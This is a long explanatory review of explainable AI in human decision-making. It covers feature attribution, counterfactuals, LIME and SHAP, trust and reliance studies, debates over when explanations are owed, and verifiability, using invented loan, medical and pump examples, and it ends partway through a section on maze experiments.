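# Explainable AI in real-world decisions: when explanations are needed and what they do for understanding, trust and accuracy

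## What are explanation, interpretability and trust in an AI-assisted decision?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to give people reasons for the output of AI systems whose workings they cannot follow. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a program uses past cases with known outcomes to find a rule, called a model, for predicting the outcomes of new ones. Lenders use models to score applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Often a person still makes the final decision and treats the model's output as advice.

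An explanation is information that a person receives about why an AI system produced a particular output, or about how it generally behaves. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system gets from its inputs to its output. The meanings of both words have varied. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term, and that their motives for wanting interpretability sometimes conflicted. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a University of Tübingen textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives grounds for thinking a decision good but need not describe how it was made. For example, "Our scoring rests on ten years of repayment records" justifies a loan refusal but doesn't tell the applicant what in her own file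 led to it.

### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender can illustrate these terms. It gives each applicant 0.5 points per thousand of yearly income, subtracts 10 points for every missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant who earns 40 thousand and has missed two payments gets 20 points for her income and loses 20 for the missed payments. Her score is 0, so the lender refuses her.

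Anyone who knows this rule has a global explanation, which describes the whole system and applies to every applicant. The applicant herself probably wants a local explanation, which covers a single output. Mucsányi and colleagues also illustrate local explanation with the question "Why did my loan get rejected?" and point out that answering it does not help a person understand the whole system.

The most common types of local explanation in decision support are feature attribution, counterfactual and example-based explanations. Haag (2026) focused on these in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a review of 27 articles.

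Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output, measured from a starting point that is usually the average. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 44 thousand, has 0.5 missed payments and scores 17. The refused applicant is then 17 points below average, and the attribution divides those 17 points among the inputs.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference | Points per unit | Attribution |
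|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 44 | −4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −10 | −15 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the rule of multiplying each weight by the input's difference from the average for linear models (models that add up their inputs at fixed rates) whose inputs are independent of one another. The result depends heavily on the comparison. Income earned this applicant 20 points but appears in the table as −2 because the average applicant got slightly more points for income. If the comparison were someone with the same income and no missed payments, the attributions would be 0 for income and −20 for missed payments. Both sets of numbers are correct for the same applicant and model.

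A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. She would have scored 10 and got the loan with either one fewer missed payment or an income of 60 thousand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people statements of this kind after automated decisions. Their ideal counterfactual changes the inputs as little as possible, but they grant that several varied ones may be more helpful and that it matters whether the person can change the input. She cannot undo a missed payment, and to earn 60 thousand she would need a pay rise of half her salary.

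Counterfactuals describe what the score depends on, and Wachter and colleagues state that these dependencies "need not reflect reality". For example, Lipton notes that people can raise their credit score by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. The lender might describe four people who borrowed before it adopted the formula, each with an income near 40 thousand and two missed payments, and report that three failed to repay.

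None of these explanations shows whether the applicant would have repaid, and so whether the refusal was right. The attribution and the counterfactuals depend only on the formula, and they could be just as exact if the lender took off 10 points for every vowel in the surname. The past cases are better evidence because they include real outcomes, but there are only four, and she may resemble the one borrower who repaid. The lender won't find out later either, because she has no loan to repay.

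### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

The lender's formula hardly needs separate explanations. As Lundberg and Lee put it, a simple model is its own best explanation.

Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be readable. A model is simulatable if a person could go through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and each weight has a meaning that a person can grasp. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Researchers still use these categories. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by all three, though it applies the last to the path from input to output. It also limits the depth of its decision trees, which are branching series of questions, so that a person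 can follow them.

By this standard, whether a model is interpretable depends little on its type. The lender's two-line formula is simulatable, but the same kind of formula with 800 inputs would not be. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, and that a large one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Even so, the American credit-scoring company FICO, in a 2011 report that Lipton cites, gave interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, a close relative of the invented lender's formula.

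A model is opaque when no person can follow it in this way. People usually accept an opaque model for its accuracy, since complex models often predict best on large datasets. To get reasons for its output, they need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given that output. Human explanations are similar in some ways. Lipton observes that people explain their decisions without being able to describe how their brains work, as a loan officer does when she says why she turned someone down. The reasons a language model writes out for its answer are similar too, because the computation that produced the answer may not match them.

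LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is one of two post-hoc methods that come up constantly in this field. It approximates the opaque model around a single case with a simpler one. The method creates many altered copies of the case by removing parts of it, such as words from a text, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation. If a model has classed a patient as having flu, the output might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The formula holds only for cases similar to that patient's, so features that matter there may be unimportant for the model as a whole.

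SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average prediction and brings in the inputs of the actual case one after another, recording how the prediction moves. In the lender's formula the order makes no difference. It does once inputs interact. Suppose the lender takes off a further 6 points from anyone who earns under 42 thousand and has missed at least two payments. The applicant now scores −6, which is 23 points below the average applicant. Change the average applicant's income first, and income accounts for −2 and missed payments for −21. Change the missed payments first, and they account for −15 and income for −8. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives −5 for income and −18 for missed payments. (The full method also averages over many applicants instead of starting from one typical person.)

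Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, this is the only division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input counts for more. The proof does not show that people will understand the shares. The shares are also usually approximated, so their faithfulness (how accurately they describe what produced the output) must be tested separately.

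Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build readable models from the start. Whether a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one depends on the task. If it does, there seems to be little reason to use the opaque one, but if it predicts worse, someone has to weigh the additional errors against the gain in understanding.

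The problem is older than LIME and SHAP. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics, could answer "why?" by printing the rule it was applying. One such rule held that an infected patient who lived in California's San Joaquin Valley might have a fungal infection. MYCIN could display this rule but could not justify it, because it contained no information about why living there mattered. Users cared about explanations. In a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for medical systems, explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. From the mid-1980s, developers tried to fit explanations to the user's knowledge and goals. Research on explanation then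 declined along with expert systems, in what Mueller and colleagues call an "Explainability Winter" of roughly two decades. The spread of neural networks in the 2010s revived the research and led to the post-hoc methods. These methods have a harder task, because the rules inside a neural network do not come from an expert who could put them into words.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

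What counts as understandable depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues say that specialists may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), the philosophers Zhou and Danks go further and argue that a model is interpretable only for a given audience with given goals.

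Developers want to find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that the classifier will be less accurate on other texts, and knows roughly what to fix.

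The decision-maker is the person who uses the output to decide, such as a loan officer or a doctor. Her concern is narrower than that of others involved only in that she wants to know whether to act on the output for the case in front of her. An explanation can help if it relates to information she has and the model lacks. For example, it might cite two missed payments that a loan officer knows were caused by a bank's error.

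A decision subject is the person about whom a decision is made. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for explanations given to decision subjects: to help them understand why the decision was made, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change to get a better result. These aims can call for different information. "With an income of 60 thousand you would have got the loan" tells an applicant what to change but gives little help with an appeal. If the explanation says that the file contains two missed payments, the applicant can object that there was only one.

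Auditors, inside or outside the organisation, need to know whether the system as a whole is lawful and who is accountable for it. A single attribution helps them little. A good accuracy score does not help much either because, as Lipton says, it offers little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. Auditors need the model itself or a large number of its decisions, and sometimes the training data.

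These interests conflict with one another and with those of the organisation, which may want to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals partly because they disclose so little of the model. But the refused applicant can still work out from the two counterfactuals above that the lender weighs one missed payment as heavily as 20 thousand of income.

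### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that the system will serve her well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what she does with the system's advice, and they measure it by whether she follows the advice. Trust and reliance don't always match. An officer with little faith in a model may follow it because her manager expects her to, or because she has 40 files to clear before lunch. Another may think highly of the model and still overrule it on a case she knows well.

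Trust can also apply to different things. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Lipton argues that if trust is only confidence that a model performs well, a record of accuracy would be enough, and interpretability would serve no purpose. He suggests that trust could also mean being comfortable with handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets right as well as how often it is right.

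Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Counting how often people follow the AI does not distinguish between these, as a second invented case shows. Two loan officers each judge 100 past loans whose outcomes are on file, with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them. Without the advice, each officer would be right on 70.

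| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 75 | 12 | 87 | 83 |
| Officer B | 70 | 17 | 87 | 73 |

Both officers follow the model 87 times. Officer A rejects eight of its errors and makes 83 correct decisions, more than she or the model would make alone. This is called complementary performance. Officer B does better with the model than without it, and a study that compared him only with unaided officers would show a benefit. But he would have made seven fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation.

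Complementary performance is possible only if the person and the model err on different cases, or at least if the person can recognise some of the model's errors. Haag describes the purpose of human-AI collaboration as each side making up for the other's weaknesses. Lipton argues that if a model fails only where people fail too, handing over the decision has no expected downside, but if it fails on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge. In the second situation, an explanation can improve accuracy only if it helps the officer tell the 20 bad recommendations from the 80 good ones. An explanation that persuaded her to accept all 100 would raise her trust and reliance but leave her accuracy at the model's 80%.

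## When does an AI decision need an explanation?

Many AI systems never give reasons for their output, and few people want any. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They argue that nobody needs an explanation when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when the problem is so well studied and the system so well validated in real use that people trust it despite occasional mistakes. Sorting letters probably meets both conditions. Collision avoidance meets only the second, since a failure could kill everyone on board. Hamilton Mann makes a similar point in the Stanford Social Innovation Review about autocorrect and film recommendations, where he thinks users care mainly about whether the system works.

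### What the problem formulation leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for an explanation comes from an incomplete problem formulation. Developers have to turn what people want into something a machine can optimise, such as a low error rate on past loans, and the formulation is incomplete if it omits something that matters. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure where a missile is can calculate how unsure they are and allow for it, but they can't do that for a consideration that nobody put into the model.

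Safety is one reason an AI decision may need an explanation. The developers of a complex system cannot list every situation in which it might fail, so they cannot test them all. An explanation might show them that the system depends on a pattern that will not hold elsewhere. For example, LIME showed that a classifier used the word "Posting" to recognise atheists.

Ethical concerns can also create a need for explanation. A lender may want a fair model, but its notion of fairness may be too abstract to program fully. Even if the lender explicitly protects certain groups, the model may have biases the lender did not anticipate. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text. Nobody set out to build gender bias into them, and developers noticed it only afterwards.

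A system may also optimise a poor substitute for the real objective, or have objectives that conflict. A clinical system might recommend whichever drug lowers cholesterol most without considering whether patients will keep taking it. A doctor who learns that the system considered only cholesterol can add what she knows about the patient. In other cases, developers want both privacy and accurate prediction, for example, but don't know exactly how much of one they must give up for the other, and someone may have to decide case by case.

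The cholesterol example also raises a problem for the condition about validation. Suppose a hospital has used the system for ten years and cholesterol readings in its trials fell as predicted. Despite that good record, we would know little about patients outside the trials who stopped taking the drug after a month. Validation covers only measured outcomes, so an outcome missing from the system's formulation may also be missing from its validation.

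Incompleteness is also a matter of degree. Almost every formulation leaves something out, so if any gap were enough, nearly every AI decision would need an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the need depends on what is missing and how severe the gap is, but they offer this as a hypothesis and set no threshold. They also say explanations are only one way to make such gaps visible. The hospital, for example, could have found its problem by asking patients whether they still took the drug.

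### Who is asking

Both of Doshi-Velez and Kim's conditions describe the problem and the system. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, accept them but argue that the need for an explanation also depends on how people and the system share the work, and on who wants the explanation. They grade explanations as not helpful, beneficial or critical. If an operator steers a robot entirely by remote control, the robot has nothing to explain. They think a robot with full control also needs no explanation, particularly when its reasons are obvious. Explanations are often critical between these extremes, where a system advises a person who makes the final decision, as in medical diagnosis or search and rescue.

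The same system can need explaining to different degrees for different people. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a diagnostic system with such a good record that its users are willing to rely on it without an explanation. Medical researchers might still want to know what it has learned about the disease, and a regulator might want to confirm that it treats groups of patients fairly. This seems right, and it means we can't decide whether a system needs explaining without specifying who the explanation is for.

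Their claim about full control is more doubtful. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, comes close to the opposite view. It finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Both positions have some merit, because when no person makes the decision, nobody is there to read an explanation at the time, but also nobody to stop a mistake.

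### The argument that reliability is enough

Some philosophers reject the demand for explanations even in high-stakes decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London disputes the view that a medical system, or the expert using it, must be able to justify each recommendation from causal knowledge of the field. He replies that medicine often lacks such knowledge, and that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes his conclusion that putting explainability ahead of accuracy in such fields is unwarranted. Doing so can harm patients by leaving some diseases undiagnosed and putting some people through unnecessary tests.

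Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that a person may believe an AI system's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor is justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose set by an AI system because the system is reliable, even if nobody can tell her why it chose that dose.

Buijsman explains that reliability in their sense depends not only on test scores but also on how people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm, and on whether its output is a sound indicator for the decision. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test and still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Checking this requires knowing the system's inputs, but not how it combines them.

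Krishnan (2020) responds to three common reasons for wanting explanations. She argues that decision-makers don't need them to justify what they do because, as Durán and Jongsma also argue, a reliable method is justification enough. She argues that people don't need them to detect discrimination either, because an auditor can compare outcomes between groups, and developers can correct many biases, without knowing how the model works. The third reason is that a decision-maker has to reconcile her own judgement with the machine's. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough for this.

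Buijsman thinks all these arguments rest on the idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The standard example, from the philosopher John Rawls, is a criminal trial, which sometimes convicts an innocent person but is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough. Buijsman argues that even if outcomes are what matter, it does not follow that we should choose the most accurate system, because the system's outputs are usually not the outcomes.

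### Accurate advice and the person who receives it

An invented example shows how much the person making the final decision can matter. An opaque system recommends the right chemotherapy dose for 90 of 100 patients, and a readable system does so for 85. Doctors using the opaque system override 10 right doses and correct 3 wrong ones, so 83 patients get the right dose. Doctors using the readable system can see what it considered, and they override only 3 right doses and correct 6 wrong ones, so 88 patients get the right dose. More patients get the right dose with the less accurate system, although the reverse would be true if doctors accepted every recommendation.

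The two halves of this example need separate evidence. There is a fair amount for the first half, that people waste good advice. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right about 55.5% of reviews on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019), participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

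People can also stop paying attention because the advice is good. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications and had to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They knew what accuracy to expect, practised with the system on 8 applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results below come from the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The result for each system is the unaided recruiters' average plus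 the system's estimated effect.

| AI support | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The study is best known for finding that recruiters with the 85% system did worse than those with the 75% system, but the evidence for this is weak. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer on the score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision, but it is still only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

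The finding about effort is firmer. In Dell'Acqua's model, checking an application takes effort, so people skip it once the AI's advice makes them sure enough. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 10 seconds more on each application than the other groups, while those with the 85% system spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the weaker AI seems to have increased recruiters' effort, rather than the better AI reducing it. Buijsman reports that recruiters with the better system also made fewer clicks, but chance could easily explain that difference.

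Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% system alone would have been right on 85% of the applications, while the recruiters who used it were right on about 74%. Most retellings omit this comparison. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. He also notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. They described one system as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" with "some". Any of these differences in wording could have caused the effect. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

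None of the recruiters saw an explanation, so we cannot know from this study whether explanations would have helped. Explanations might have led the recruiters to check the advice more carefully, or they might have made the advice more convincing, so that the recruiters checked it even less often. The study supports Buijsman's point that decisions made with a system's advice can be less accurate than the system itself, but it supports Collins's remedy at least as well as it supports explanations.

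The evidence is thinner for the second half of the example, that explanations improve what people do with advice. Buijsman grants that feature attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference to reliance and performance in experiments, but he notes that they did not help people predict the system's output either. He therefore thinks the experiments tested explanations that failed to explain, and show little about what real understanding would do. That may be right, but it also makes his claim hard to refute, since he can set aside any disappointing result in the same way. His positive evidence is a handful of studies. In one, by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

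### Contesting and correcting decisions

Buijsman also argues that people need explanations to challenge wrong decisions. A refused loan applicant may accept every fact in her file and still think that the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them. To argue that, she has to know what led to the refusal, and she can't learn this from the data or the model's accuracy.

Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose a way around this, in which people suggest a different decision rule and test it against the system's own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly what rule an opaque system follows, so it is hard to say how the suggested rule differs. An applicant who merely produces another rule that would have given her the loan has not shown that the lender should adopt it.

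Organisations also need to stop mistakes from recurring. Sometimes they can guess the cause without an explanation. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the similar shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious. Most errors have less obvious causes. Even when developers understand an error, they can often do little except retrain the system with different data, and Buijsman admits that the hope of targeted repairs is "to some extent wishful thinking".

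He also makes the larger concession that there is no argument from outcomes against using an opaque system if it still leads to better results after all the problems with reliance and correction are counted. He and London therefore share a standard on this part of the question, but they disagree about how often an accurate opaque system will meet it once people are using it.

### Reasons as something owed to people

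Other philosophers think people affected by a decision are owed reasons even if the reasons improve nothing. Vredenburgh (2022), whose argument Buijsman also summarises, starts from a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules in advance to work towards their goals, and they need reasons afterwards to hold someone to account. For example, an applicant who knows how heavily missed payments count can wait to apply until her record improves. Vaassen (2022) similarly argues that opaque decisions make it harder for people to shape their lives according to their own preferences. Chan (2023) argues that a doctor must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy.

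Lazar (2024) starts from the fact that AI systems give some people power over others. In a democracy, those who hold power must exercise it with proper authority and by legitimate procedures, and Lazar thinks this requires explanations. Good results do not remove the requirement, just as a wise ruler's good decisions would not make his rule democratic.

If two lenders refuse exactly the same applicants but only one gives reasons, the reliability argument gives no grounds for preferring either. On the procedural view, the lender that gives no reasons wrongs its applicants even when every refusal is correct.

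It is less clear how much information this view requires. Loi and colleagues (2021) and, in earlier work, Buijsman himself proposed that organisations publish what a system is for, how its designers turned that purpose into technical goals, and how well it performs. People can use this information to object to the system as a whole. It is much less useful for challenging a single decision, and a system that is acceptable overall can still treat one applicant wrongly.

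Buijsman thinks that nobody can yet properly explain most advanced AI, so a strict requirement to explain every output would rule it out of high-stakes decisions. Robbins (2019) avoids this problem by arguing that the decision needs explaining, not the system. Buijsman builds on this argument by proposing ways to divide the work between AI and people. In one of his examples, a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possibilities for doctors to consider and tests that would narrow them down. It does not tell them whether the patient has sepsis, and they explain their diagnosis by the test results. In another example, a health insurer automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee examines every other claim without AI assistance, so each rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

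These arrangements seem to avoid much of the problem, but they don't remove the AI's influence. If the sepsis system never suggests the right test, that omission won't appear in the doctors' explanation. An employee at the insurer may also guess that she was given her claims because the system scored them low. She still has to find her own grounds for rejecting a claim, which is more than someone has to do when only approving a machine's recommendation.

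### What explanations cost

The discussion so far has considered only one cost of explanations, a possible loss of accuracy. In *Identifying the “Right” Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues count seven kinds of cost, including that one, and argue that an explanation is worth giving only if its total benefits to society are greater. Design is another cost, because an explanation that suits a radiologist will not suit a patient, so developers may have to build several. That work can also delay a product's release.

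Explanations can cause other problems once the system is in use. To explain a decision later, an organisation has to keep a record of it, which takes storage and conflicts with the privacy principle of deleting personal data early. An explanation may also reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Rosenfeld and Richardson mention security systems, where an explanation meant for the designer would be dangerous if an attacker obtained it. Giving reasons also creates precedents. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of two missed payments, it will find it awkward to accept the next applicant who has missed two.

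The benefits of explanations grow with the harm that a system can do. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that explaining a music recommendation brings little benefit, while explaining what a self-driving car recognised in an image could help investigators find the cause of a crash. This is a sensible rough guide, but it fits poorly with the procedural arguments. Legitimacy has no agreed monetary value, and if a loan applicant has a right to reasons, the lender can't refuse to give them because they would be expensive to produce.

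### Four cases

The criteria depend on different facts about a decision, and the table sets out these facts for four cases.

| Case | Harm from an error | Validation in use | Does a person act on the output? | Who might be owed reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal-code sorting | Usually a late letter | Easy | No | Almost nobody |
| Collision avoidance | Many deaths | Extensive | Depends on the system | Crash investigators, relatives |
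| Chemotherapy dose | Injury or death | Depends on the patients studied | Yes, a doctor | The patient |
| Refused loan | Lost opportunity | Poor, because refused applicants have no loan to repay | Often, a loan officer | The applicant |

By all the criteria, postal-code sorting doesn't need an explanation for every letter. Errors do little harm, people notice them when letters arrive late, and they don't affect anyone's autonomy. An explanation of why the machine confuses 7 with 1 would still be useful to an engineer trying to reduce the errors.

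Doshi-Velez and Kim class aircraft collision avoidance with systems that work without human intervention, and on that description validation is enough. But if pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre, the system is advising people in a life-or-death decision, and Rosenfeld and Richardson's scheme would tend to make an explanation critical. A pilot with seconds to react has no time to read one, though, and hesitation could be fatal. During the flight, I would side with the argument that reliability is enough. That argument does not extend to the investigation after a collision, when there is time to study the system's reasons and they could prevent another.

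The criteria conflict most over the chemotherapy dose. If the system has done well in patients like this one, Durán and Jongsma would let the doctor trust it, and London would add that using a less accurate but readable system could lead to more deaths. Buijsman would worry that the system's output is the decision itself, which leaves the doctor only to accept or override it. The system's goal may also be incomplete, since the best dose for shrinking the tumour may be wrong for a violinist who would accept a slightly higher risk of relapse to keep the feeling in her fingers. Her doctor can discover this without an explanation of the particular dose, by knowing that the system considers only the tumour and asking the patient what she wants. By Chan's argument, the dose itself should still be explained, because the patient may want to know why she should have this dose and not a lower one.

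The reliability argument is hard to apply to the refused loan, because the lender cannot measure how often its refusals are right. For the same reason, Krishnan's comparison between groups can show that the lender refuses one group more often, but not whether it wrongly refuses that group more often. The procedural arguments are strongest here, and American law already requires banks to give the main reasons for a refusal. However, applicants could use detailed reasons to game the score.

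Like the insurer, a lender could approve high-scoring applications automatically and leave the rest to loan officers who do not see the score. Every refused applicant would then get reasons from a person. But if the officers judge those files less accurately than the model would, as the invented officers in the earlier example did when working alone, more applicants would get the wrong decision. Someone who cares only about outcomes would reject that trade-off, but Vredenburgh or Lazar could accept it.

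## Why is a document easier to check than an operational recommendation?

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, but in some other uses of AI the right answer is already written down and a person can look it up. If a property firm uses AI to find the rent in each of its leases, and the AI gives a monthly rent of £4,200 for one shop, an employee can open the lease and read the rent clause. If a factory uses AI to monitor its pumps, and the AI predicts that one will fail within two weeks, the engineer on duty has no document to check the prediction against.

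The pump is an example of an operational setting, meaning ongoing work in which people act on AI advice under time pressure, with many inputs, and learn the outcome only later.

| Question | Rent figure from a lease | Alert that a pump will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer in view? | Yes, in the rent clause | No, the failure has not happened |
| Are the inputs few enough to survey? | Usually, one document and often one clause | No, thousands of readings from several sensors |
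| Is the rule known? | Yes, the rent is whatever the clause sets | Partly: engineers know common causes of failure, but not the pattern the model learned |
| How soon does the outcome appear? | As soon as someone reads the clause | In days or weeks, or never if someone repairs the pump first |
| How much time is there? | Usually hours or days | Perhaps minutes before the engineer must decide whether to stop the line |
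| Do conditions change? | Only if the parties amend the lease | Yes, with wear, load and new sensors |

Like the lender, the engineer may also never find out what would have happened otherwise. If she replaces a bearing and the pump keeps running, she may not learn whether the old bearing would have failed, although its condition might give her a clue.

Explanations in the two cases contain different information. For the rent, the AI can highlight the clause it used, and that clause is evidence about the rent. It would be just as good if the AI had found it by luck. For the pump, a typical explanation is a feature attribution, which describes the model. It might assign most of the alert to vibration and a little to temperature. An engineer can use this to get some idea why the model raised the alert, but she still doesn't know whether the pump will fail.

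### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check whether the AI's recommendation is correct. One of their examples is a maze. Finding a route through it may take a long search, but checking a drawn route only requires following the line. If the AI answers only that a route exists, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. With the route drawn in, she can catch the AI's mistakes and work only on the mazes it got wrong.

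The same kind of explanation can let a reader verify one answer but not another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights his birthplace in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, as in Fok and Weld's example.

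Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five where they judged that it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves after the results were public, so the results could have influenced the labels. The right label is also not always obvious. For example, they count written rationales as allowing verification for trivia questions but not, in one study, for multiple-choice questions about a long document.

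Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly and works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the rest herself, so she gets 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% right.

Feature attributions seldom let people check whether a recommendation is right. At best they expose a serious fault, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But a model can also be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it issues a pump alert because of high vibration that actually comes from a loose floor plate. Or it can be right for a bad reason, which may lead an engineer to dismiss a correct alert. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to diagnose the pump from scratch. Some outcomes also depend on things nobody has measured, such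 as how hard the night shift will run the pump, so no explanation could confirm the prediction.

Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the person can verify the output. This seems right for the rent clause, but it doesn't apply to developers looking for faults in a model.

Uncertain outcomes also complicate the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the person's strategy, so that following the AI is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the person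 would. In the rent example, the two definitions nearly coincide because the employee can find out whether the AI is right before she decides, whereas the engineer has to decide based on probabilities.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether overreliance depends on verification cost, the time and effort needed to check an output. They suspected that earlier experiments had found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 online participants worked on mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze.

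The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. In the main design, participants practised with feedback, then worked on 30 mazes without it, or 15 if the mazes were hard. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. People guessing at random would accept 25% of the wrong suggestions.

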